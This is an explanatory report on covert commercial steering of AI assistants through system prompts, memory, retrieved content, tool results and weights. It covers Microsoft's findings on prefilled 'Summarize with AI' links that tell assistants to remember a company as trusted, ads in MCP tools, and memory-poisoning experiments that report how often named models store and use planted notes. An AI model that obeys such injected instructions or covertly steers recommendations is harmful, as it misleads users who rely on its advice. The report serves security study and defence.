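# Covert commercial steering of AI assistant recommendations through persistent preferences

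## What commercial steering is and how a preference lasts between conversations

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. People ask assistants which laptop to buy or where to put their savings, and many assistants can also search the web, remember things about the user and do tasks such as booking a hotel. Commercial steering changes what an assistant would otherwise recommend in a way that serves the interests of a seller or of the company that offers the assistant (the provider). It is covert if nobody tells the user about it in a way they would notice and understand.

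Steering can be limited to a single answer, but it matters more when it rests on a persistent preference, meaning a leaning towards a product, company or source that lasts beyond the conversation in which it arose. A conversation does not ordinarily change a language model's weights, the numbers set during training. A preference that reappears in a later conversation must therefore be stored in something the assistant uses again. There are four possibilities: the standing instructions that come before the user's first message, the notes the assistant keeps about the user, the web pages and other outside material it reads, and the weights themselves.

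### How an assistant arrives at a recommendation

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, describes how the model converts the text so far into numbers, computes a probability for every possible next token, and draws one. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The text so far includes the user's question and anything else the assistant's software has added. A brand name is also a sequence of tokens, so a preference for a brand amounts to a higher probability that its name will follow a certain kind of question.

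Because an assistant draws each token at random, the same question can get different answers. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, points out that this happens even at a low "temperature", the setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. An assistant therefore recommends a brand at some rate when asked the same question repeatedly.

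Those rates can be very uneven even when no one has paid to influence them. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) put 250 questions about business and consumer services to three systems, five times each. For 204 of the questions, at least one of the ten brands tracked in the relevant industry appeared in 80% or more of the answers, though 55 of the questions already named one of the brands. The paper suggests three reasons why certain brands recur: how often they occur in the training text, which documents the system fetches, and later tuning on human ratings, which rewards answers that name several plausible options. It does not measure these effects separately. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells this kind of auditing.

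### The four places where a leaning can sit

The first is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. The provider can write it, and so can an operator, a business that builds its own service on someone else's model. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, an operator called Acme tells its shop assistant not to bring up other stores and, if a customer asks about them, to steer the conversation back to Acme's products. Under these rules, the assistant should obey. In *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for Anthropic's assistant Claude, Askell and Carlsmith likewise want the model to follow an odd-looking operator instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason and the potential for harm is low.

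A single sentence in a system prompt applies to every user's conversations on that service until its author changes it. Users usually cannot read it. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, Anthropic publishes its own system prompts while other laboratories keep theirs private. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to never using system messages in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity, and its *Model Spec* forbids its models to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal. Neither rule prevents a shop from having a model promote the shop's own goods.

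Memory works on a smaller scale, as a store of notes about one user that the assistant reads again in later conversations. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources the assistant may use. The assistant can save a note at the user's request or on its own. In some other products, a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to keep.

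An outsider can also get the assistant to save a note, without direct access to the memory store. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an attacker puts text into a web page or document that the assistant will read for the user, and the text induces the assistant to save something false. In one example, a marketing page causes the assistant to save a note that the user prefers "Brand X drinks". Many systems retrieve notes by their similarity to the current question, so a note like this can go unused through weeks of unrelated conversations, then affect the answer when the user asks what to order for a party.

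A saved note lasts until somebody deletes it, and deleting the chat that produced it may not remove it. Each note affects one user, but the same page can plant the same note for everyone whose assistant reads it. ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers and sometimes lists sources under an answer, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and the list may not show every factor behind a response. Remembered details can also shape ChatGPT's search queries, and therefore which pages it reads before answering.

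Those pages and the results of tools are the third place. Tools are outside programs an assistant can call, such as a hotel-booking service. Anyone who publishes a page that the assistant retrieves can write here, and so can whoever runs the search index or supplies the product list. OpenAI gives instructions in tool output no authority by default, and Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat instructions inside search results as information and not as commands. That rule helps against a page that orders the assistant to recommend something, but much less against a page that only praises the product, since the assistant reads pages to use what they contain. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a set of experiments on brand recommendations, found that product text written in an authoritative style could move the model away from a well-known brand that it otherwise kept recommending. When every brand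 adopted the style, the model went back to the well-known one.

This kind of leaning persists without the assistant storing anything. It lasts as long as the page stays online and the search system keeps fetching it, and it reaches everyone whose question leads the system to that page. Users can open the links an answer cites but cannot see why the system chose them. An outsider would need the retrieval index or its ranking scores to find out whether money had affected the choice, and Qiu and Mei (2026) note in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that outside auditors typically have neither.

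A preference can also be stored in the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The company that trains the model controls them directly. Anyone whose writing or ratings enter the training data has some indirect influence, and *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) cites work in which a generic set of preference data was enough to install preferences. A preference in the weights lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Until then, it is present in every service built on that model, including those whose operators don't know about it. People can't read it directly, as they can a note or a prompt. A user could notice it only in the model's answers, and one person sees only a small sample of those.

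### Who is behind the influence

Qiu and Mei distinguish three sources of commercial influence. In paid advertising, an outside company pays the platform to advance its interests, which produces a sponsored preference. In self-preferencing, the platform favours its own products without outside payment. In the third, an outsider exploits prompts, retrieved documents or product descriptions without the platform's cooperation, which produces an injected preference. Acme's shop assistant is closest to self-preferencing, though it is not an exact fit because Acme runs the service but did not build the model.

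Paid influence, self-preferencing and manipulation by outsiders can all produce the same answer, but they call for different remedies. Qiu and Mei match disclosure to the first, antitrust enforcement to the second and platform security to the third. Showing that an assistant favours a brand therefore doesn't establish who arranged it, if anyone did. Even a provider's sincere promise to carry no advertisements doesn't rule out steering, because sellers can still shape the pages that the assistant reads.

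### Influence as a difference between two rates

If every recommendation is a matter of rates, and models have favourites anyway, then influence has to mean a change in the rate. Qiu and Mei define it as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here P(x | …) is the probability that the assistant recommends the promoted product x, or that the user selects it, under the conditions after the bar. The user's preferences are u, and c is the context, such as the question and the conversation around it. The commercial intervention is π, for example a line in the system prompt or a planted note, and ∅ means no intervention. The second term is the baseline.

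The "do" comes from the study of cause and effect and marks a condition that someone sets from outside, as an experimenter would, rather than merely observes. Suppose an auditor compared users who have a note favouring a brand in memory with users who don't. The first group would hear about the brand more often, but many of them would have the note because they like the brand. The formula instead compares the same kind of user asking the same question, once with the note put in and once with it taken out.

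Suppose 2,000 conversations are matched in this way and split into two halves, one with the influence and one without. The assistant recommends the brand in 200 of the 1,000 conversations without the influence (20%) and in 350 of the 1,000 with it (35%). The size of the influence is the difference, 15 percentage points, or 150 extra recommendations per 1,000 conversations. No one can tell which 150 are extra, because about 200 of the 350 would have been made anyway and may be worded no differently from the rest. A single answer that favours the brand is therefore weak evidence of steering, even in the half where steering occurs.

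Matching is difficult because answers vary randomly, and Żatuchin also lists the phrasing of the question, the choice of model and changes in the model over time as separate sources of variation. A provider can change the system that serves a model without changing the version name, so a baseline from last month may no longer be the right one. A preference in the model's weights can't be removed for half the conversations, so the comparison needs another model, ideally the same one before the suspect training.

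The definition has two limits. Its baseline is whatever the assistant would have recommended without the intervention, which may itself be a poor recommendation or one tilted towards famous names. It also measures how much the intervention changed recommendations, not whether the change did harm. Qiu and Mei grant that a person with little time and too many options may benefit from a system that brings a relevant product to their attention, even if someone has paid for it. The formula gives the same result whether a fifteen-point shift favours a product that suits most of the people asking or one that leaves them worse off.

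### From naming a product to shaping a taste

A promoted product can appear in an assistant's answer even if nobody inserted its name. Qiu and Mei sort the ways a product can be promoted into four tiers, each harder for a reader to spot than the last.

In tier 1, the intervention selects the product itself, and a brand appears in the answer as a labelled placement or as part of the advice. Most advertising products that large providers have publicly documented are tier 1 and keep the advertisement separate from the answer.

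In Tier 2, framing, the intervention changes which category of product, or which explanation of the problem, the answer puts forward. In one of Qiu and Mei's examples, a dominant treadmill manufacturer pays for the advice to invest in a good treadmill. In another, supplement makers sponsor answers that blame tiredness on a lack of vitamins and leave out the person's habits. For each category, their formula multiplies the probability that the category comes up by the probability that the product is then named, and adds up the results over all categories. As an invented example, suppose an assistant suggests a treadmill in 20% of answers about getting fit, names the leading maker in 60% of those, and never names it elsewhere. The maker then appears in 12% of answers. If the treadmill share rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the maker appears in 30%, even if the assistant still compares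 treadmill brands fairly.

In tier 3 the intervention changes which link the assistant offers, which follow-up question it suggests, or which tool it calls. An assistant that searches for hotels through Expedia and never through Booking.com misses anything listed only on Booking.com, and the user may not know there was a choice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a related method, in which a shopping assistant asks the user about the one attribute on which the favoured product excels. The user answers truthfully, and the component that makes the final recommendation follows those answers faithfully without receiving information about a sponsor. In the paper's simulated shopping tests, an explicit instruction to steer through the questions had this effect, but a mild commercial instruction did not.

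Tier 4 covers shaping the user's own preferences over many conversations, for instance by mentioning the same brand as the natural standard until the user sees it that way. Qiu and Mei place commercial signals in an assistant's memory in this tier "by construction", because the signals affect all later interactions. This conflates the user's preferences with the assistant's record of them. A false note about Brand X changes the record, and can bias every later purchase even if the user never comes to want Brand X. Qiu and Mei acknowledge that direct evidence of commercial preference shaping in deployed systems is limited, and that much of the evidence on tiers 2 to 4 shows only what is feasible.

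### Where steering ends and ordinary advice begins

An honest recommendation can favour one company heavily and repeatedly. If an assistant names the same vacuum cleaner in nine answers out of ten because the reviews it has read agree, this is not steering, because there is no commercial intervention to remove. The same is true if it favours a famous brand because people have written a lot about it. Such a preference may be a fault in the advice, but it is part of the baseline, which is what the assistant would recommend without commercial intervention.

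An openly labelled advertisement is commercial influence under the formula if it changes the rate, but it is not concealed, provided that the label works. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce an assistant's persuasive effect, which is a reason to define covertness by what the user notices and understands rather than by whether a label exists. A label can also be lost when an assistant summarises a review site and leaves out the site's disclosure that it earns a commission. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026), a paper on the business of tailoring web content to AI systems, proposes that the label appear in the answer itself whenever the cited evidence reflects a material commercial connection. Covertness also depends on context, since a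 customer on Acme's own site can guess that Acme's assistant will favour Acme, but the same instruction to favour Acme would be covert in a general-purpose assistant.

Steering is hardest to distinguish from a preference that the user really stated. Someone who tells an assistant to suggest only Brand X has changed u, their own preferences. Because u is the same on both sides of the subtraction, the influence can be zero even if the assistant recommends Brand X every time. A planted note can match the genuine one word for word, but it belongs to π. The two notes differ only in how they got there, so telling them apart requires a record of where they came from. A note that the user never asked for isn't necessarily planted, since assistants save some notes on their own initiative and may have misread a one-off purchase as a lasting taste.

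## What has been observed in deployed assistants

Businesses have already tried to plant notes of this kind in ordinary users' assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft security researchers described links containing instructions for an assistant to remember the company behind the link as a trusted source. They called this AI Recommendation Poisoning. It is a commercial form of memory poisoning, the security term for planting unauthorised notes.

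### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember a company

The links work because most large assistants accept a question in the web address, after "?q=", and open with it already in the input box. A blog can use this to put a "Summarize with AI" button on an article. The companies in Microsoft's study added a second request to the summary request. One link asked the assistant to summarise a post and then to remember a financial blog "as the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics". A reader who clicks gets the summary, and the assistant may also save the note about the blog. Microsoft demonstrated this with an invented website, which afterwards appeared as a trusted source among the assistant's saved memories.

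The request is visible in the address when the user hovers over the button, and again in the input box. But someone who wants a quick summary has little reason to read either, so it can easily go unnoticed.

The rule that instructions in web pages carry no authority doesn't protect against pre-filled requests, because they appear as the user's own message and nothing in their wording shows that someone else wrote them.

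Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and recipe sites. Every prompt contained wording such as "remember" or "in future conversations". A summary doesn't need those words, so it is hard to dispute that they were meant to influence later conversations. Most of the examples Microsoft printed ask the assistant to treat the company as a trusted source rather than to recommend a product directly. The most aggressive ones put passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory, such as a list of a sales platform's features.

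All the cases involved real businesses, not criminals, and one was a security company. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding such buttons to a website. Promoters call these tools an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", referring to search engine optimisation, the practice of getting web pages to rank higher in search results. There are also plugins, so a site owner needs almost no technical skill.

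Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed later advice. One of these links can bias a purchase only if somebody clicks it, the assistant saves the note and uses it when a relevant question comes up, and the answer differs from the one the assistant would have given anyway. Microsoft does not report the number of clicks, although it offers its customers a search query that finds the employees who clicked. It also does not report the total number of links it examined, so we can't tell how common the practice is. Microsoft calls the practice a growing trend, but its data cover a single 60-day period and so can't show growth.

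The true number of such prompts could well be higher than 50, because the researchers counted only links in email, and many of these buttons are on web pages that nobody emails. But the harms Microsoft describes are hypothetical. In one, a small business invests its reserves in cryptocurrency on a poisoned assistant's advice and fails.

Microsoft reports that the success of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its protections for Copilot, its own assistant, include a filter for known patterns of manipulation and a page where users can view and delete saved memories. Filtering is difficult because people sometimes do want an assistant to remember a good source, and may ask for it in the same words. Blocking new requests also doesn't remove notes that an assistant saved before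 the filter existed. Laboratory experiments have measured how often assistants save planted notes and change their answers as a result, which can't be determined from the email links alone.

### Advertising that providers sell

Openly sponsored content has meanwhile become a large business. ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August.

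OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads carry a "sponsored" label, appear separately from the answer and "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". OpenAI chooses an ad by matching those submitted by advertisers with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past reactions to ads. An information panel also lists ChatGPT's memory as a source. Users can stop OpenAI from using past chats and memory to choose ads. Advertisers don't see the chats and receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

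Memory can also be used to select ads, which is quite different from planting a note in it to steer recommendations. A stored interest in running may bring up shoe ads across conversations, but OpenAI says the ad does not change the answer above it. Advertisers have since gained other ways to choose their audience. Evertune, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, lists location targeting, custom audiences and a tracking pixel (code on the advertiser's site that reports what visitors do there).

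In October OpenAI described how ChatGPT selects ads. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to look for suitable ads. A language model also reads the chat and suggests candidate ads. The system then runs an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). Qiu and Mei describe it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance, which means that ads compete on both their bids and their fit with the conversation, and the runner-up's bid helps set the price the winner pays.

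The advertising service runs separately from the system that writes the replies, so a fault in it doesn't delay an answer. The separation also makes a particular ad less likely to influence a particular answer. It is weaker evidence against a general bias towards advertisers, because a provider could create that bias through training or standing instructions, without the two systems being connected while an answer is written.

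Qiu and Mei compiled the main providers' official positions as of May 2026. Their list covers what the companies have documented, which may not be everything they do.

| Assistant | Commercial content | What the provider has stated |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below the answer on the Free and Go plans | Ads carry a label and do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | A block of ads below the answer | The whole conversation in a session can trigger an ad, and a short text explains the connection |
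| Google AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | Ads above, below and in some markets inside the summary | Ads come from existing campaigns through Google's usual auction systems |
| Meta AI | Shopping help, with no documented paid placement in the chat | Conversations may personalise ads on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchase | An algorithm ranks the products, and advertisers cannot pay to appear in related products |
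| Claude | None | No ads beside conversations, no influence from advertisers and no unsolicited product placements |

*Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026), published on 5 December, reports that Google is now preparing ads inside conversations with Gemini, its general-purpose assistant, and plans to use data from those conversations. Perplexity was among the first to introduce ads, but Quartz reports that it has been pulling back because its executives fear that ads would make users "start doubting everything". Anthropic has made its refusal to run ads a selling point, with the campaign tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", quoted in Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026).

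Newer formats also make the separation between ads and answers less simple. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with the advertised business's agent, and the business pays for that conversation. This resembles the shop assistant on Acme's own site, except that the user arrives from a general-purpose assistant and has to remember that the adviser has changed. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced ads with pictures, which appear first while ChatGPT is generating an image. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that these ads will also carry labels and remain separate from the generated image.

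### Who sees the ads in ChatGPT, and how often

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa examined ChatGPT's advertising in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the study as a "sock puppet audit", in which researchers create accounts that imitate different kinds of user and compare what each one receives. The team set up 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. They collected 3,602 ads by 191 advertisers from 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations, which is fewer than three ads per hundred conversations.

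The ads were clearly separated from the text of the answers, as OpenAI had promised. They generally promoted a company rather than an individual product. Retailers and firms in the information sector together accounted for about 57% of them.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income, or roughly 18% for every additional $10,000. The pattern held across racial groups. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of race itself, but warned that their sample was too small to settle that question. They also could not tell why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the simulated users may have had different kinds of conversation, so OpenAI may not have intended the result.

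The audit provides independent evidence that OpenAI keeps its promise to separate ads from answers on the page. Its promise that ads don't influence answers is harder to check, because that would require comparing ChatGPT's answers with and without the advertising arrangement, which OpenAI controls.

The available figures on how often shopping questions bring up an ad come from companies that sell marketing services. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports ads on 25.94% of commercial prompts in ChatGPT and 29.45% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. According to Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, the company used 50,000 prompts in 20 categories. Its rate is far above the audit's three per hundred, but the two figures are compatible because SE Ranking chose prompts with a commercial purpose and the advertising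 programme was expanding quickly.

SE Ranking found that in 96.37% of ad placements, the advertiser was not among the sources ChatGPT cited in its answer. This would be surprising if buying an ad regularly secured a place in the answer too. But the figure doesn't rule out an effect, because there is no baseline from before the companies bought ads. It also covers only citations, and ChatGPT can recommend a company without citing it.

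OpenAI has changed its rules on where ads may appear four times since March, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. In February, OpenAI stated that ads were not eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics. By August, it allowed some advertising for health and financial products. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, against 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. These ads did not necessarily break the rules, because a question about buying a health product may not count as a sensitive conversation. But ads now reach areas where bad advice can do harm. OpenAI treats the independence of answers differently from these rules, saying it "will always remain true".

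### Advertisements inside the tools that agents call

An ad below a ChatGPT answer reaches the user directly, but some ads reach the model first, in the results of a tool the assistant has called. The model may then repeat the product's name in its answer and omit that it came from a paid ad.

In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for ads in tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets an assistant find out what an outside program can do and send it requests. The program, called an MCP server, sends back a reply that is added to the text the model reads before it continues. For example, a shopping server might return a list of products with a paid one at the top.

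In November 2026 the researchers gathered 332,130 addresses of possible servers from public sources, such as directories and software registries. Of these, 101,363 responded without requiring a login and listed their functions. The researchers called only functions that appeared safe and did not change anything, using questions a language model wrote for each one. They then searched the servers' descriptions and replies for signs of advertising and had language models classify the likely cases using a common set of definitions.

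The researchers found evidence of ads on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that responded. Of these, 226 returned ads in reply to the researchers' questions. Ads were rarer still in MCP software that people install on their own computers, with 52 cases among 122,656 packages. These shares count every server equally, however many people use it, so they are a poor guide to how often users see ads. They are also probably too low, because the researchers could not examine servers that require a login and asked only a limited set of questions.

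Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads checked had an explicit sponsored label. In 42.2% of the ads, all five elements the researchers looked for were missing: that label, the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad, a statement of the commercial relationship and a separation from unpaid results. Almost two thirds of the links hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the server operator's own site. An ordinary web ad-blocking list recognised just 4.5% of the links.

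The servers' ads varied with the question much more than their disclosures did. The team put the same questions repeatedly to 171 tools that return ads, then changed either the topic or the purpose, for instance from general interest to buying. They measured how much the ads overlapped, from 0 (entirely different) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.938 when a question was repeated. It fell by 0.42 when the topic changed and by 0.40 when only the purpose changed. In 45% of the tools, however, changing the topic made no difference to the ads. Each tool disclosed its ads in the same way whether the question was general or commercial.

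Nearly all the operators' ads were affiliate links, which earn a commission for whoever supplied the link if the user buys something. The service wem3.ai, for example, routes links through its own address to earn a commission, possibly on results that it would have returned anyway. Affiliate links don't steer recommendations if the list and its order stay the same, although they give the operator a reason to favour products that pay. Operators had also inserted 197 ads as sponsored items on nine servers, and these can change both which products the agent receives and how they rank.

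Pouryousef and colleagues tried to trace the source of 5,163 ads. The operators had inserted 54.4% of them, while 41.7% had no identifiable source. They also found 173 advertising networks that target AI agents and assistants, but only ten servers mentioned one in their descriptions. A rule that applied only to the networks would therefore miss many of the ads. They propose that each paid result carry standard fields, including the advertiser and the link's destination, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model wrote.

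The study covers the process only up to the server's reply, so it does not measure how often a model recommends the paid product or how often a label in the reply also appears in the model's answer. But once a user connects such a server to an assistant, they can receive its paid results every time the assistant calls it.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can collect email links, labelled ads and tool results, but they can't do the same for a line in a private system prompt or a preference added in training. For this reason, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that labels offer limited reassurance.

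None of this field evidence shows a provider secretly selling influence over its assistant's answers. Qiu and Mei likewise knew of no publicly documented product with an open auction for inserting sponsored content into the generated text, although academic researchers have designed such auctions, including some in which advertisers would bid on individual tokens. A secret arrangement would not appear in public documentation, and an audit of labelled ads would not detect it either. There is thus no public evidence of secret selling, but the evidence that answers are independent comes largely from the providers' own statements.

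Providers defend labelled advertising mainly as a way to pay for free and low-cost access. OpenAI argues that keeping those plans fast and reliable takes costly computing equipment, which ads help to fund. People who don't want ads can buy a more expensive plan, or stay on the free one and accept fewer messages a day. The company also argues that people often use ChatGPT to compare products, when a relevant ad may help them find something they would have missed. EconoTimes reports that, by OpenAI's figures, ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the end of August. But if the audit's finding on users' income holds for real users, poorer people see more of the advertising that pays for free access.

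In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the ads. This is some evidence that people tolerate the ads, but not that the answers are unbiased, because users who never noticed a bias would have no reason to trust ChatGPT less. Protecting their reputation gives providers a strong reason to keep answers independent, but that reason is weaker when users are unlikely to discover that recommendations have been sold. Perplexity's executives thought that even visible ads could reduce users' trust, and the company turned to subscriptions and sales to businesses.

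## Experiments on planting preferences in an assistant's memory

A planted preference biases a recommendation only if the assistant saves it to memory, retrieves it in a later conversation, and uses it in its answer. Laboratory experiments can follow all three steps, unlike Microsoft's field study, because the researchers run the assistant themselves and see every note in its memory.

Pulipaka and colleagues express the three steps in notation. Call the store of notes M. In the first conversation, the user's input U consists of a question q and some outside material d, such as a web page to summarise. A writing process W decides what to save, so the memory afterwards is

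M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

which means the old notes plus whatever W added. Later the user starts a new conversation with the input U′. A retrieval process R picks notes from M′, and the model G produces the answer y from the new input and those notes:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The attacker controls only d and has no part in the second conversation, where the page no longer appears.

The writing process W may be the model that talks to the user, as in ChatGPT, or a separate memory manager, as in systems built on the open-source software Mem0. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the memory manager received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so it could save a planted statement only if the statement appeared in the reply.

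Products also differ in how they retrieve notes. Some show the model every note each time, some search for the notes most similar to the question, and some have a second model choose which notes to show.

### From one note to several biased answers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant stores a planted brand preference 50% of the time. When a user later asks about that kind of product, the assistant has a 60% chance of retrieving the stored preference and, if it does, a 60% chance of using it. The chance that the planted preference affects any one such answer is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18%.

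A planted note has about a 45% chance of affecting at least one of five relevant conversations. Once stored, it has a 36% chance of affecting each one, so the chance that it affects none of the five is 0.64⁵, or about 11%, and the chance that it affects at least one is about 89%. The assistant stores the note only half the time, which reduces the overall chance to about 45%. Treating the five conversations as separate 18% chances would give 63%, which is too high because all five depend on whether the assistant stored the note in the first place.

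The harm is also uneven. Half of the people in this example never get a biased answer, while the other half get an average of 1.8 in five conversations. The calculation assumes that the five conversations are independent once the assistant has stored the note. If the user keeps asking similar questions, the assistant will tend to retrieve and use the note in all five conversations or in none, and the 45% falls towards 18%.

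### Storage, retrieval and use measured separately

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 700 pairs, each with a document and a false note that an attacker might want an assistant to save. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, emails and computer code. In 500 pairs, the note concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances. Of these, 211 were commercial notes that promoted a brand or disparaged a competitor. In the other 200 pairs, the note concerned an agent's actions, such as sending files to the wrong address.

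The researchers used an automated search to find a single form of attack that worked across many documents and notes. They tested it on six models current in spring 2026. The table gives the results for the 500 notes about preferences, beliefs and circumstances.

| Model | Stored when the assistant writes its own notes | Stored when a separate manager writes them | Used in the answer, once retrieved for a related question |
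|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 85% |

No model resisted at every stage. The two GPT models stored almost all the notes but used them least, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the fewest but used more than two thirds of those it retrieved. Adding a separate manager reduced storage for every model. In a smaller test with five managers, storage ranged from 24% to 64% depending on the manager.

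A seller would need more skill to influence some models than others. A cruder attack from earlier work, which adds a fake user review to the document, almost never worked on the GPT models and never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when these models wrote their own notes. It succeeded between 62% and 79% of the time on the other three models.

Whether a stored note was retrieved depended mainly on whether the question was related to it. When a separate model chose the notes, it retrieved the planted one for 90–95% of related questions and 3–8% of unrelated ones. This selectivity suits a seller, who gains nothing when the note is retrieved for an unrelated question. Similarity search retrieved the planted note about as often for related questions, even with 40 to 60 notes in the store.

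Notes that promoted a product influenced 41.5% of answers on average, the highest rate for any kind of note about the user. The rate ranged from 20% for GPT-5.4 to 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It is probably higher for shopping questions, because half of the test questions were unrelated to the note. Models sometimes recommended the planted brand unprompted. Notes that disparaged a competitor influenced 33.8% of answers.

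These rates overstate the influence in one respect. They are based on a language model's judgment of whether an answer reflected the note, even slightly, and not on a comparison of answers with and without the note. Many of the brands were famous, such as KitchenAid and Samsung, so an assistant might well have recommended them anyway.

With all three stages combined, planted notes about preferences, beliefs and circumstances affected 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and at most 1% of unrelated ones. For agent actions, the range was 3% to 66%. The low end was due to Claude Sonnet 4.6 storing only 6.5% of the notes about actions.

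The researchers had to reconstruct parts of the commercial products, in some cases from leaked or inferred system prompts, and GPT-5.5 stored fewer notes when they gave it a setup modelled on Claude or Gemini. They therefore also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted note 24 times, and Kimi 22 times. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results confirm that real products can store such notes but don't show how often a new attack would succeed.

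### What happens as memory fills up

After months of use, an assistant's memory holds many genuine notes, which compete with a planted one for retrieval. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging. The researchers added an attacker's instruction to one tool result, usually in the first task, and then let the agent continue as normal. They repeated this with five memory systems and counted how many later tasks served the attacker's objective. Each of the four settings had only one objective, so the results show how planted instructions in general affect later tasks, rather than how far they bias an assistant towards particular products.

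With a basic attack and tasks from a single setting, four of the five systems stored the instruction about 98% of the time, and Mem0 stored it 61% of the time. The systems varied more in how often they retrieved it, from 33% of later tasks for Graphiti to 90% for A-MEM. In one case the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned only short facts that left it out. Between 8% and 21% of later tasks served the attacker, rising to between 9% and 46% when the researchers tuned the attack to each memory system.

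The researchers then filled the memory with about 50 earlier conversations and tested the systems on a mix of tasks from all four settings. Every system stored the instruction about as often as it did with the same mix of tasks and no history, but retrieved it less often, and the instruction affected fewer later tasks. It affected none in Letta and about 5% in Memora, the most affected system. Even so, 45% of the sequences with Memora contained at least one affected task. As in the example of five conversations, a low rate per task can add up over long use.

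In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a more persistent effect. They wrote 1,227 test cases, each with genuine background, one or more planted notes and a later request that had a correct and a corrupted answer. Across ten models without defences, 62.55% of responses to the later requests gave the corrupted answer. Without the planted notes, the same models answered correctly 94.4% of the time, so ordinary error explains very little of the effect.

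The rate depended on the form the false information took. A single false note corrupted 45% of answers. Several harmless-looking notes that misled only in combination corrupted 52%, and notes that took effect only in a particular situation corrupted 77%. The target was a stored preference in 661 of the cases. But the scenarios came from coding, desktop, office, software-tool and web-assistant tasks, and the results don't separate preferences about products from others, such as how to format a file.

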